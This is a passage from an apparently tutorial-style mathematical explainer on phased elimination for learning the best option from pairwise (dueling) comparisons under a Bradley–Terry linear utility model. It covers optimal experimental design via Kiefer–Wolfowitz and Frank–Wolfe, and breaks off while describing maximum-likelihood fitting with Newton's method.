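# Phased elimination for learning from pairwise preferences with linear utilities: how the sample-complexity and error bounds are derived

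## Learning which option is best from pairwise choices

Phased elimination is a method for finding the best of a fixed set of options when the only evidence is people's choices between two options at a time. The options might be shoes in an online shop, summaries of an article or replies from a chatbot. A computer program (the learner) picks two options, shows them to a person and records which one the person prefers. After enough comparisons, the learner drops the options that are clearly worse and compares the rest more precisely. Most of the theory concerns how many comparisons the learner needs to name the best option while keeping the probability of error below a chosen limit, such as one in twenty.

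A practical reason to ask for choices instead of ratings is that people often find it easier to say which of two items they prefer than to score each item from 0 to 10, as Saha and Asi (2024) observe in *DP-Dueling*. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) add in *Replicable Dueling Bandits* that ratings are inconsistent from one annotator to the next. But each choice carries very little information, so it matters a good deal which pairs the learner asks about. The same question comes up in training reward models for language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as a problem of sequential experimental design.

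### Options, utilities and duels

Suppose there are K options, which most papers call "arms" after the slot machines that gave bandit problems their name. Each option has a known feature vector x, a list of d numbers describing it. These could be price, weight and colour for a shoe, or the output of a neural network for a piece of text. The linear utility assumption is that option x has value w\*·x, where w\* is a vector of d weights that the learner does not know. The same w\* applies to all options and comparisons.

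A duel is one comparison of two options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that x beats y is

P(x beats y) = σ(w\*·x − w\*·y), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which equals one half at u = 0 and approaches 1 as u grows, so the better option usually wins but can still lose. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) combines the same two assumptions and obtains Bradley–Terry as the two-option case of the multinomial logit model, in which a person picks one favourite from a longer list.

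All the calculations below use the same example, which has four options with two features each and true weights w\* = (0.8, 0.4).

| Option | Utility | Gap Δ to the best | Chance of beating (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.231 |
| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.310 |
| (1,0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.401 |
| (1,1) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The learner starts with the four feature vectors, a permitted failure probability δ = 0.05, and the bound ‖w\*‖ ≤ 1 on the length of w\* (the true length is about 0.89). It has no other information about the weights. It must identify (1,1) as the best option, although (1,0) beats it in two duels out of five.

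That much noise is realistic. Deb and colleagues cite a project in which people comparing language-model outputs agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two people who both followed the Bradley–Terry model with the same weights would agree that often on a pair whose utilities differ by about 1.65, which is more than any difference in the example.

The linear assumption makes large problems manageable. With 1,000 options, a learner that estimated every pair separately would need to hold duels on all 499,500 pairs. With 20 features, it has only 20 unknown weights to estimate, and any duel helps to estimate them. But the assumption can be false. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) describes linear methods as having limited practical use because real utilities are often nonlinear in the features. The Bradley–Terry model can also fail, for instance when A is usually preferred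 to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Only differences can be learned

Adding 5 to the utility of every option does not change the probability that x beats y, because the fives cancel in σ((w\*·x + 5) − (w\*·y + 5)). Duels therefore cannot show whether people like the options at all. Four excellent shoes and four terrible ones produce the same data if the differences in utility within each set are the same. For the same reason, duels cannot reveal the weight of a feature that has the same value for every option, such as a constant 1 added as an intercept. This does not matter for finding the best option, since the ranking depends only on differences in utility.

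The scale of the utilities, unlike their level, affects the observed choices. Doubling w\* in the example would raise the chance that (1,1) beats (0,0) from 0.769 to 0.917. Utility has a definite unit here because the difference in utility between two options is the logarithm of the odds that the better one wins.

The probability that x beats y in a duel is therefore σ(w\*·z), which depends on the two options only through their difference vector z = x − y. The six pairs in the example give only four difference vectors, apart from sign: (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1). For instance, (1,0) against (0,0) and (1,1) against (0,1) both have z = (1,0), so a duel on either pair gives the same information about the weights.

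Readers who know some statistics will recognise logistic regression. The difference vector z plays the part of the explanatory variables, the answer o (1 if x won, 0 if y won) is the binary outcome, and w\* is the vector of coefficients. There is no intercept, because an option that duels an identical copy of itself must win half the time. Swapping the order of the two options turns z into −z and o into 1 − o, and since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the likelihood stays the same. Saha and Asi write the log-likelihood of the duels held so far, for a candidate weight vector w, as

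L(w) = Σ [o log σ(w·z) + (1 − o) log σ(−w·z)],

with the sum running over duels. Setting its derivative to zero gives the equation that the fitted weights ŵ must satisfy:

Σ (o − σ(ŵ·z)) z = 0.

For each feature, the fitted model's predicted wins must equal the observed wins when both are weighted by that feature. Suppose the learner has observed 100 duels between (1,0) and (0,0), and (1,0) won 69 of them. The equation reduces to σ(ŵ₁) = 0.69, so ŵ₁ = log(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.80. The second weight is still unknown because no duel so far has compared options that differ in the second feature.

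To say how well a set of duels covers a given direction, the theory uses a matrix norm. For a positive definite matrix M, the norm of z is ‖z‖_M = √(zᵀMz). The relevant matrix is the inverse of the design matrix V = Σ z zᵀ, again summed over duels. Suppose the learner now holds 100 duels of (1,0) against (0,0) and 25 of (0,1) against (0,0). Then V is diagonal with entries 100 and 25, and

- ‖(1,0)‖ in the V⁻¹ norm is √(1/100) = 0.1;
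- ‖(0,1)‖ is √(1/25) = 0.2;
- ‖(1,1)‖ is √(1/100 + 1/25) ≈ 0.224.

The norm is large where the estimated difference is still uncertain. The last line is for the pair (1,1) against (0,0), on which the learner has run no duels. The learner can still estimate that difference, with only slightly more uncertainty than the difference along the second feature, because the linear assumption lets it use evidence from other pairs.

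### The minimum slope κ

The norm does not account for differences in how informative duels are. A duel's outcome has variance σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u is the true utility difference, and this variance equals the slope σ'(u) of the logistic function. Where the curve is flat, a large change in u barely changes the win probability, so the outcomes give little information about the size of u.

| Utility difference u | Chance the better option wins | Slope σ'(u) | 1/σ'(u) |
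|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 0.802 | 0.159 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0000454 | 22,000 |

After n duels between two options whose utilities differ by u, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(n σ'(u)). Duels are therefore most informative about the size of the difference when the options are almost evenly matched, and measuring a difference near 10 to a given accuracy takes about 5,500 times as many duels as measuring one near 0. At a difference of 10, the weaker option wins about once in 22,000 duels, so it will almost certainly never win in a run of 100. If it never wins, the likelihood keeps increasing as the fitted difference grows, and there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

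The minimum slope κ is the smallest value of σ' over the utility differences that can occur. It enters the bounds because an error of e in a win probability corresponds to an error of at most e/κ in a utility difference. For example, an error of one percentage point in the win probability corresponds to a utility error of up to 0.064 when κ = 0.157 and up to 0.57 when κ = 0.0177.

"Can occur" leaves room for interpretation, and papers differ. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, give their algorithm the smallest slope over the actual difference vectors at the true w\*, and so does *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). In the example the largest true difference is 1.2, so this number is σ'(1.2) ≈ 0.178. A learner cannot compute it, since it depends on the unknown weights, and must make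 do with a lower bound. Deb and colleagues build in such a bound by taking the worst case over every weight vector in a known set. In the example that set is the disc ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and the longest difference vectors, (1,1) and (1,−1), have length √2. No utility difference can then exceed √2, which gives

κ = σ'(√2) ≈ 0.157.

This is the value for all later calculations with the four options. It also covers fitted weights, provided they stay inside the disc.

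Saha, in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, and Saha and Asi define κ more cautiously, as the minimum slope over all estimates within distance 1 of w\* and all difference vectors of length up to 2. If ‖w\*‖ can be as large as 1, an estimate can have length 2, so the utility difference can reach 4 and κ falls to 0.0177. Even with the example's shorter difference vectors, κ would be about 0.053, a third of 0.157. The main term in Saha and Asi's number of duels is proportional to 1/κ², so reducing κ to a third makes that term about nine times as large.

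Here, κ never exceeds 0.25, small values are bad, and 1/κ grows exponentially with the largest possible utility difference. Many papers instead use κ for the reciprocal, so large values are bad. One sign of this is a κ that multiplies a bound, as in a result that *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* reports for utilities modelled by wide neural networks.

### Four goals

A method of comparing pairs that works well for one goal may work badly for another, so a bound means little until the goal is specified. Four goals are common.

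One goal is to name the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few duels as possible. Jun and colleagues adopt this goal and require the guarantee to hold for every possible w\*. In the example, the learner must answer (1,1) in at least 95% of runs. The difficulty depends on the gap between the best option and the runner-up, here 0.4. If the two were tied, a learner trying to separate them might never stop.

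An easier goal is to find an option within ε of the best, again with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.5, both (1,1) and (1,0) would be acceptable, but with any ε below 0.4, only the best option would be. Ties cause no problem under this goal because either option is acceptable.

Sometimes the learner has a fixed budget of T duels, after which it recommends an option. The natural measure is then simple regret, the utility lost by the recommendation, excluding any lost during the duels. Recommending (1,0) has a simple regret of 0.4, and recommending (0,1) has a simple regret of 0.8.

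Cumulative regret counts exactly that. It suits a shop or a search engine, where the options shown during learning affect real customers. Saha, like Deb and colleagues, defines the regret of each duel as the average gap of its two options, w\*·x\* − (w\*·x + w\*·y)/2, where x\* is the best option. Saha and Asi use the sum of the two gaps, so their figures are twice as large. Papers without features usually measure gaps in win probability instead of utility. Saha shows that the two measures agree up to constant factors when ‖w\*‖ ≤ 1.

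The example shows how the goals differ. Duels of (1,0) against (0,0) and of (1,1) against (0,1) share the difference vector (1,0), so they are equally informative. By the average-gap measure, the first adds 0.8 to cumulative regret and the second adds 0.4. A learner judged only on its final answer has no reason to prefer either duel. One that minimises cumulative regret should always prefer the second, and should eventually compare (1,1) with itself, which adds no regret but provides no information.

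Cumulative regret also makes it unsuitable to treat each pair as a single arm, count a win for the first option as its reward, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm. This is possible because a duel is a logistic observation on z, but Saha points out that the algorithm would converge on the pair with the most lopsided outcome, which is the best option against the worst. In the example, it would settle on (1,1) against (0,0) and incur a regret of 0.6 in every duel from then on.

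*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) compared five ways of choosing pairs in experiments with a fixed budget, and concluded that rules designed for cumulative regret do not necessarily do well at identifying the best option. There are also goals besides these four. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* studies how to get the right answer on every pair in a given set, which requires more than finding the winner.

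### The loop

Phased elimination keeps a target error ξ and an active set of options still in contention. The active set starts with all K options. The target error in phase ℓ is ξ = 2^(−ℓ), so it starts at 1/2 and halves with each phase. Each phase has five steps.

1. Choose the pairs. From the difference vectors of the active options, decide which pairs to compare and what share of the duels each should get, using the statistical theory of optimal design.
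2. Hold the duels. Make the total large enough to bring every estimated utility difference between active options within ξ of the truth, with high probability.
3. Fit the weights by logistic regression on the answers from this phase.
4. Remove every option whose fitted utility falls below that of some other active option by more than the phase's error could explain.
5. Halve the target error and start the next phase with the survivors.

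The loop ends when one option is left. If any option within ε of the best is good enough, the loop can end earlier, once ξ is small enough that every remaining option is that close. When the goal is to minimize cumulative regret and duels must continue, Saha and Asi's algorithm compares the last option with itself for the remaining rounds.

The learner halves the error in each phase, rather than aiming for a very small one immediately, because it does not know the gaps. Each halving takes roughly four times as many duels, so high accuracy is worthwhile only among options that coarse measurements cannot separate. In the example, (0,0) should be eliminated early because its gap is 1.2. The runner-up (1,0), with a gap of 0.4, determines how long the procedure lasts.

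Within each phase, the learner chooses all the pairs in advance and looks at the answers only after the last duel. It therefore can't use a surprising early answer to choose a better next question, but the data form a fixed design, which allows narrower confidence bounds. According to Jun and colleagues, these bounds are narrower by a factor of about √d than bounds that remain valid when each question depends on earlier answers.

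### Where the method came from

Before phased elimination was used on duels, Auer and Ortner (2011) applied it in *UCB Revisited* to the plain bandit problem, where the learner tries one arm at a time and sees a numerical reward. Their algorithm starts with a guess of 1 for the unknown gap, samples every surviving arm often enough to detect a gap of that size, deletes the arms that are provably worse, and halves the guess. They credit similar elimination schemes to Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, whose goal was to identify a best arm rather than to limit regret. The arms had no features, so the learner could not use a reward from one arm to learn about another.

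Linear bandits added features to the problem by giving an arm with feature vector x an expected reward of w\*·x. In *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014), Soare and colleagues connected the search for the best arm to optimal experimental design. They proposed a phased algorithm and noticed that the learner needs to estimate differences between arms, even though it samples individual arms. In *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019), Fiez and colleagues extended this work to problems where the vectors the learner can measure may be entirely different from those among which it must choose the best.

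Research on learning from pairwise choices began separately. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) traces the dueling bandit problem to a 2009 paper by Yue and colleagues. It credits Yue and Joachims, in 2011, with a simple elimination strategy whose cumulative regret grows at the best possible rate. The options in this work, like Auer and Ortner's arms, had no features.

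Jun and colleagues combined the two lines of work. In their version, the measurable vectors are the differences x − y, the candidates for best are the options themselves, and the noise is logistic. They knew of no earlier work that described duels this way. Their algorithm starts with a preliminary batch of data, then uses the weights fitted in each phase to plan the next phase's duels. Saha and Asi's algorithm is closer to the five steps above. It chooses an optimal design over pairs, fits the weights, eliminates options and halves ξ. The main difference is that it adds random noise to the tallies of answers to protect the privacy of the people who gave them, and so needs extra duels. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) builds three algorithms on phased elimination for linear bandits whose rewards arrive late.

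## Choosing which pairs to compare

The uncertainty ‖z‖ in the V⁻¹ norm depends on which duels the learner runs, not on who wins them. The learner can therefore compute the uncertainty of any plan before the phase begins and choose the plan that makes it smallest.

### What the design should minimise

Let λ(z) be the share of the phase's duels that goes to the pair with difference vector z. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1. The design matrix for an average duel is

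V(λ) = Σ λ(z) z zᵀ,

and after N duels V = N·V(λ). The squared uncertainty of a difference z is therefore ‖z‖² in the V(λ)⁻¹ norm, divided by N. From here on, ‖z‖² without further comment means the squared norm for V(λ)⁻¹, before the division by N.

The phase has to bring every utility difference between surviving options within the target error ξ, so the worst-measured difference determines how long the phase lasts. The confidence bound in the next section is proportional to ‖z‖/√N. To push it below ξ for every z, the learner needs a number of duels proportional to g(λ)/ξ², where

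g(λ) = the largest ‖z‖² over all differences between surviving options.

This number g(λ) is the value of the design, and halving it halves the length of the phase. A design is G-optimal if it has the smallest possible value.

Here are four designs for the first phase of the example, when all four options are active. The middle columns give ‖z‖² for each difference vector.

| Design | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,−1) | Value | det V(λ) |
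|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, equal shares | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.44 |
| (1,0) v (0,0) and (0,1) v (0,0), half each | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Each other option v (0,0), a third each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 |
| (1,1) v (0,0) and (1,0) v (0,1), half each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last design uses only the two diagonal pairs. Its matrix V(λ) is the identity, so ‖z‖² is the ordinary squared length of z. This design needs two thirds as many duels as equal shares, even though it never compares (1,1) with the runner-up (1,0).

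The third row matches every candidate against one fixed baseline, which is a common way to run comparisons in practice. It measures each option's advantage over the baseline well, with ‖z‖² = 2 throughout. But the learner also has to rank (1,0) against (0,1), and the error in that difference combines the errors of two separate measurements. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* addresses the same problem for a learner that samples single arms. A design that measures every arm well can leave the norm of a difference up to twice the largest norm of an arm, so ‖z‖² can be up to four times as large, compared with three times in the third row. The paper therefore also proposes a design that optimises over differences directly.

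Equal shares work fairly well in the example because the four options are spread evenly, but they can work very badly in other cases. Suppose that 1,000 options have two features, and that only one option has a nonzero second feature, equal to 1. Then only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, give any information about the second weight, so the value of equal shares is at least 1/0.002 = 500, compared with 2 for the best design.

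The designs above treat duels of the same length as equally informative. The later discussion of options that almost always win covers designs that also weight each duel by its slope σ'.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

The 2 in the last row is no accident. Suppose that the difference vectors of the active options span all d dimensions. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the following three statements about a design λ are equivalent:

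- λ minimises g(λ), so it is G-optimal;
- λ maximises log det V(λ), which statisticians call D-optimality, after the determinant;
- g(λ) = d.

In addition, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 pairs.

So the smallest possible value is the number of features, regardless of how many options there are, how they lie in feature space or what units the features have. With 1,000 options and 20 features, the best design has value 20 and needs at most 210 of the 499,500 pairs. The list of options can also be infinite. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), which uses the theorem to design preference data, states it for any compact set of feature vectors.

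The volume of the confidence region for the weights w\* is proportional to 1/√det V, so a D-optimal design minimizes that volume, while a G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty in any single difference. The same design is optimal under both criteria, but they can rank other designs differently. In the table, the baseline design has a larger determinant than the design in the second row but a worse value under the G-optimal criterion.

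The proof is short and rests on two facts. One is a trace identity. For any design, the average of ‖z‖², weighted by the shares, is

Σ λ(z) zᵀV(λ)⁻¹z = trace(V(λ)⁻¹ Σ λ(z) z zᵀ) = trace(I) = d.

A maximum is never below an average, so g(λ) ≥ d for every design. The other fact is the gradient of the log determinant. If a matrix A changes with t, the derivative of log det A is trace(A⁻¹ dA/dt). Raising the share of z by a small amount adds that amount of z zᵀ to V(λ), so

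∂ log det V(λ) / ∂λ(z) = trace(V(λ)⁻¹ z zᵀ) = ‖z‖².

An extra duel therefore raises the determinant fastest when it compares the pair whose difference has the largest uncertainty, which is why the two criteria coincide.

Let λ maximise log det V. Suppose we move a small amount of weight to a single pair z, taking it from all pairs in proportion to their weights. The rate of change of log det V is ‖z‖² minus the weighted average of ‖z‖² over all pairs. That average is d, so the rate is ‖z‖² − d. At a maximum no such move can increase log det V, so ‖z‖² ≤ d for every z. Together with g(λ) ≥ d, this gives g(λ) = d, the smallest value any design can have.

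For the converse, suppose g(λ) = d. Moving from λ towards any other design μ changes log det V at the rate Σ μ(z)‖z‖² − d, which is at most zero. Since log det V is concave in the shares, λ maximises it. A maximiser always exists, so the minimum of g is d, and the three statements are equivalent.

At the optimum, no ‖z‖² exceeds d and their weighted average equals d, so every pair with a positive share must have ‖z‖² equal to d. This can be used to check a design by hand. The last row of the table passes the check because the two diagonals have ‖z‖² = d = 2, and the differences with ‖z‖² = 1 receive no duels.

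The limit on the number of pairs comes from counting dimensions. Each z zᵀ is a symmetric d×d matrix, and the space of such matrices has dimension d(d+1)/2. If a design uses more pairs than that, their matrices are linearly dependent, so there are numbers v(z), not all zero, with Σ v(z) z zᵀ = 0. Multiplying by V(λ)⁻¹ and taking the trace gives d·Σ v(z) = 0, so the v(z) add up to zero. The learner can then add a multiple of v to the shares without changing their total or V(λ), and increase the multiple until some share reaches zero. This removes a pair, and the learner can repeat the step until at most d(d+1)/2 pairs are left.

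The last argument also shows that more than one design can be optimal. According to *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008), the optimal matrix is unique because log det is strictly concave, but more than one set of shares may produce it. For instance, when two pairs have the same difference vector, the learner can split their joint share between them in any proportion.

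Geometrically, the theorem means that the points with ‖z‖² ≤ d for the optimal design form the smallest ellipsoid, centred at the origin, that contains all the difference vectors, and that the pairs worth comparing lie on its surface. In the first phase, the ellipsoid is a circle of radius √2, with the two diagonals on it and the shorter differences inside.

### Computing the design

For four options, one can guess the answer and check it. For larger problems, the usual method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) credits this form of it to Fedorov in 1972. The algorithm starts from any design whose pairs span the space, such as one that gives each pair an equal share, and then repeats three steps.

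1. Compute ‖z‖² for every pair, and let m be the largest.
2. If m ≤ (1 + ε)d, stop.
3. Otherwise multiply every share by 1 − γ and give the freed share γ to the pair that attained m, where γ = (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). Return to step 1.

Step 3 moves the design toward the pair with the largest ‖z‖² because log det V increases fastest in that direction. Along it, log det V equals (d − 1) log(1 − γ) + log(1 + γ(m − 1)) plus a constant, and setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for the best step size γ. The theorem shows that the minimum is d, so the test in step 2 can measure how far the design is from the optimum without using the optimal design itself. A design that passes needs at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible number of duels, before rounding to whole duels.

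In the example, equal shares give m = 3, so γ = 1/4, and the algorithm moves a quarter of the duels to (1,1) v (0,0). The determinant rises from 0.44 to 0.5, but the value also rises, from 3 to 4, because (1,0) v (0,1) has lost a quarter of its share. The next step, with γ = 1/3, brings the value back to 3, and the two after that lower it to 2.67 and 2.5. After k steps the value is 2 + 2/k, so getting within 10% of the optimum of 2 takes 10 steps and getting within 1% takes 100.

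This is slow for so small a problem because each step shrinks the shares of the four unhelpful pairs but never eliminates them. Away steps fix this by letting the algorithm remove pairs. At each step, it finds the pair with the largest ‖z‖² and the pair in use with the smallest, and acts on the one whose ‖z‖² is further from d. If that is the pair with the smallest value, the algorithm reduces its share, to zero if necessary. Starting again from equal shares, this version takes three ordinary steps, drops the four unhelpful pairs one after another, and reaches an exact half-and-half split at the eighth step. *An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers* (2023) proves that the method converges at a linear rate from the start, meaning that the remaining error shrinks geometrically, and reports a large speed-up over Fedorov's version.

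The number of steps hardly depends on the number of pairs. *Conditional Gradient Methods* gives a bound for the basic algorithm started from equal shares on n vectors: the determinant is within a factor e^(−ε) of the best after 4d(log log n + 3/2) + 28d/ε steps. For 1,000 options, 20 features and ε = 1, that is about 890 steps, and a billion pairs would add fewer than 40. A determinant too small by a factor of e sounds poor, but det V grows as the twentieth power of the number of duels, so about 5% more duels make up for it. (The bound concerns the determinant. For the worst single difference, the learner still has to rely on the test in step 2.)

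A better starting point, due to Kumar and Yıldırım, removes the dependence on the number of candidates. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits* (2021) uses it to reach twice the optimal value in O(d log log d) steps. When people answer the duels, it is worth optimizing further, because a design with twice the optimal value needs twice as many answers as an optimal one, and the extra answers cost far more than a few more seconds of computing.

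### Searching through all the pairs

The work in each step does grow with the number of options. With K options there are about K²/2 pairs, and computing zᵀV(λ)⁻¹z directly takes about d² multiplications for each pair. That comes to about 200 million multiplications per step for 1,000 options and d = 20 features, which is feasible on a laptop, and 18 trillion for 15,000 options and 400 features.

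Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, cut this cost by using the fact that the pairs all come from the same K options. They factorise the inverse as V⁻¹ = UᵀU, which gives

‖x − y‖² in the V⁻¹ norm = the ordinary squared distance between Ux and Uy.

The program multiplies each option by U once, and then needs about d operations per pair instead of d². The most uncertain pair is the one whose transformed points are furthest apart.

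Their other shortcut makes the work per pair independent of the number of features. When the learner adds a duel with difference vector z, the Sherman–Morrison formula for updating an inverse implies that every pair's squared norm falls by (v·x − v·y)². Here v = V⁻¹z/√(1 + ‖z‖²), with V and the norm taken before the update. The program computes v·x once for each option, and then each pair needs only one subtraction, one squaring and one update. A Frank–Wolfe step also adds a multiple of a single z zᵀ to the matrix, after multiplying it by 1 − γ, so the same shortcut applies there with an adjustment for the scale.

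Guo and colleagues choose a batch of distinct pairs to add to existing data, whereas phased elimination chooses each pair's share of the duels and may repeat a pair hundreds of times. The exact batch problem is NP-hard, so they add pairs greedily, each time taking the one that raises log det V most. This achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible increase. Adding a duel never raises the other pairs' norms, so a previously computed norm is an upper bound on the current one. A "lazy" version of the algorithm therefore recomputes only the pairs that might still have the largest norm. On 112.5 million pairs with 400 features, the plain greedy algorithm ran for more than ten days, while the version with factorisation and lazy evaluation finished in under an hour. Lazy evaluation helps much less when there are few features, because each new duel then changes the ranking of most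 other pairs.

Their experiments also give evidence on whether the determinant is a sensible target for real human answers. On comparisons of medical images, sushi and films, models generally predicted better when fitted to the greedily chosen pairs than to randomly chosen ones. The exception was a film dataset with only 10 features, where the advantage disappeared once the batch reached 100 comparisons. With so few weights to estimate, a batch of that size covers all directions even when the pairs are random.

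An optimal design never uses an option whose features are a weighted average of other active options' features, because replacing it with one of those others would give a difference with a larger norm. The learner can therefore also leave such options out of the search for pairs, though it still has to estimate their utilities and decide whether to keep them. When there are few features and many options, most options can sometimes be left out of the search.

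*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) applies the Frank–Wolfe loop to language-model data and runs it once, whereas phased elimination runs it at the start of every phase.

### How the design changes as options drop out

Suppose an early phase removes (0,0), the weakest option in the example. Three options are left, and their differences are (1,−1), (1,0) and (0,1). Both diagonals were needed before, but one of them involved (0,0), so the learner must find a new design. Giving each of the three remaining pairs a third of the duels produces

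V(λ) = ⅓ × [2, −1; −1, 2], with inverse [2, 1; 1, 2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. All three differences then have ‖z‖² = 2. Since 2 is the number of dimensions, the theorem guarantees that no other design on these three pairs is better. This design uses d(d+1)/2 = 3 pairs, the most that an optimal design can need in two dimensions.

Removing an option has not improved the value. Removing options reduces the number of duels needed only when the differences between the remaining options span fewer dimensions, or when the remaining options' closeness lets the learner use pairs from outside the active set, as described below.

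Now suppose that (0,1) is also eliminated. The survivors (1,0) and (1,1) differ only in the second feature, so their difference (0,1) spans a single dimension. The matrix V(λ) then has no inverse in two dimensions, but comparing the survivors doesn't require one because their first features are equal. Yang and Tan (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, handle the same situation for single arms by projecting the feature vectors onto the subspace spanned by the remaining arms and finding the optimal design there. In the example, the projected difference is 1, all duels go to the one remaining pair, and the value is 1. For the same target error, the phase needs half as many duels as with three survivors, apart from a logarithmic factor.

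The differences between n surviving options span at most n − 1 dimensions, so the value is at most the smaller of d and n − 1. With 20 features, n − 1 is the smaller bound once 20 or fewer options are left.

Computing a new design in each phase is worth the time. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* proves that in some linear problems where the learner samples single arms, any fixed allocation chosen without knowing the weights needs about d times as many samples as the best allocation for the true weights.

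### Duels with options already removed

So far the learner has held duels only between survivors. But its task is to measure the differences between survivors, and other pairs can help with that. In the phase with three survivors, it could bring back the discarded (0,0) and give a quarter of the duels to (1,1) v (0,0), and the other three quarters to (1,0) v (0,1). Then

V(λ) = [1, −½; −½, 1],

which is exactly 1.5 times the matrix for survivors only. Every duel is worth one and a half of the old ones, and ‖z‖² falls from 2 to 4/3 for all three differences. A phase that needed 900 duels now needs 600.

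Comparing the diagonals helps because they are longer than the difference vectors (1,0) and (0,1), and together they cover both features. The short vectors correspond to pairs with close utilities, so the noise in the answers is large relative to the effect. No other split does better. By symmetry the best matrix has equal diagonal entries, and giving any share to the short pairs lowers these entries below 1. The best matrix therefore has 1 on the diagonal and −t off it. The short differences then have ‖z‖² = 1/(1 − t²), which increases with t, and the long one has 2/(1 + t), which decreases. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at t = ½, where both are 4/3.

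*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* calls this kind of problem transductive. In each phase, its algorithm RAGE finds the allocation over all permitted measurements that minimises the largest ‖z‖² over the survivors' differences. Sometimes the learner cannot measure the candidates themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a barman lets a customer taste affordable whiskies so that he can recommend an expensive one.

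The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem no longer applies, as 4/3 is less than d = 2. Its proof requires the average and the maximum to be taken over the same set of vectors, and here the sets differ. The learner therefore has no known target value for deciding when to stop Frank–Wolfe. Yang and Tan give this as a reason to avoid such designs, and say that only heuristic solutions without convergence guarantees exist. That seems too pessimistic, at least for small problems, because the objective is still convex in the shares and can be written as a semidefinite program, for which reliable solvers exist. Their concern is serious when there are millions of pairs.

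How much the learner can gain from using removed options depends on how far apart the survivors are. For a single difference z, *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* shows that the best value is at most 1/c², where c is the factor by which z can be stretched before it leaves the convex hull of the permitted vectors and their negatives. In the example with all pairs permitted, this hull is the square with corners (±1, ±1). If (1,0) and (1,1) are the last survivors, their difference (0,1) is on the edge, so c = 1 and the removed options don't help. Suppose instead that the list also contained (1, 0.9), with utility 1.16, and that this option and (1,1) were the last two. Their difference is (0, 0.1), so c = 10. Duelling them directly has value 1, but duelling (1,1) with the removed (1,0) has value 0.01, so the learner needs a hundredth as many duels.

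That saving depends heavily on the assumption that utility is linear. The learner uses the effect of a large change in the second feature to infer the effect of a change one tenth the size, from 0.9 to 1. If people care less about the last tenth than about the first, this estimate will be wrong, and more duels will not correct it.

When the learner is judged only on its final recommendation, it can compare any pair of options. Every duel counts equally, whichever options it compares, so only the number of duels matters. This setting includes both identifying the best option with the fewest duels and minimising simple regret under a fixed budget.

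Under cumulative regret, each duel also adds the average gap of its two options to the regret. In the phase with three survivors, splitting the duels equally among their three pairs adds 0.4 per duel on average. The design that brings back (0,0) adds 0.6 per duel but needs only two thirds as many duels, so the total is the same. When only (1,0) and (1,1) are left, bringing back removed options is worse, because splitting the duels between the two diagonal pairs measures the difference (0,1) exactly as well as duelling the survivors but adds 0.6 per duel instead of 0.2.

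The general argument for comparing only surviving options is that their gaps shrink along with the target error. Any option still active in a late phase is nearly as good as the best, so a duel between two such options adds little regret, whatever w\* is. A removed option's gap stays the same, so using it in the late phases, which have the most duels, can add much more regret. Without knowing the gaps, the learner cannot be sure that the extra information from such duels will outweigh the added regret.

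The survivors-only rule gives a simple guarantee but does not always minimize regret. With (1, 1) and (1, 0.9) left, a direct duel incurs a regret of 0.02, while a duel between (1, 1) and (1, 0) incurs 0.2, ten times as much. But the learner needs only a hundredth as many duels of the second kind, so its total regret for the phase is a tenth as large. In *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits*, Wagenmaker, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2021) build an algorithm for ordinary linear bandits that plans each action by weighing the information it yields against the reward it gives up.

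## Estimating the utilities and proving the confidence bound

After choosing a design, the learner runs the duels and fits weights ŵ to the answers. Before it can remove any option, it needs a high-probability bound on how far a fitted difference ŵ·z can be from the true difference w\*·z.

### Fitting the weights

The fitted weights maximise the log-likelihood L(w). Its gradient is Σ (o − σ(w·z)) z, and its matrix of second derivatives is −Σ σ'(w·z) z zᵀ. Since σ' is positive everywhere, this matrix is negative definite whenever the difference vectors z span all d dimensions. L(w) is then strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum, and any w where the gradient is zero is that maximum.

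The equation usually has no closed-form solution, so programs use Newton's method. Starting from some w, often zero, each step adds

(Σ σ'(w·z) z zᵀ)⁻¹ Σ (o − σ(w·z)) z

to w, and a handful of steps is usually enough.

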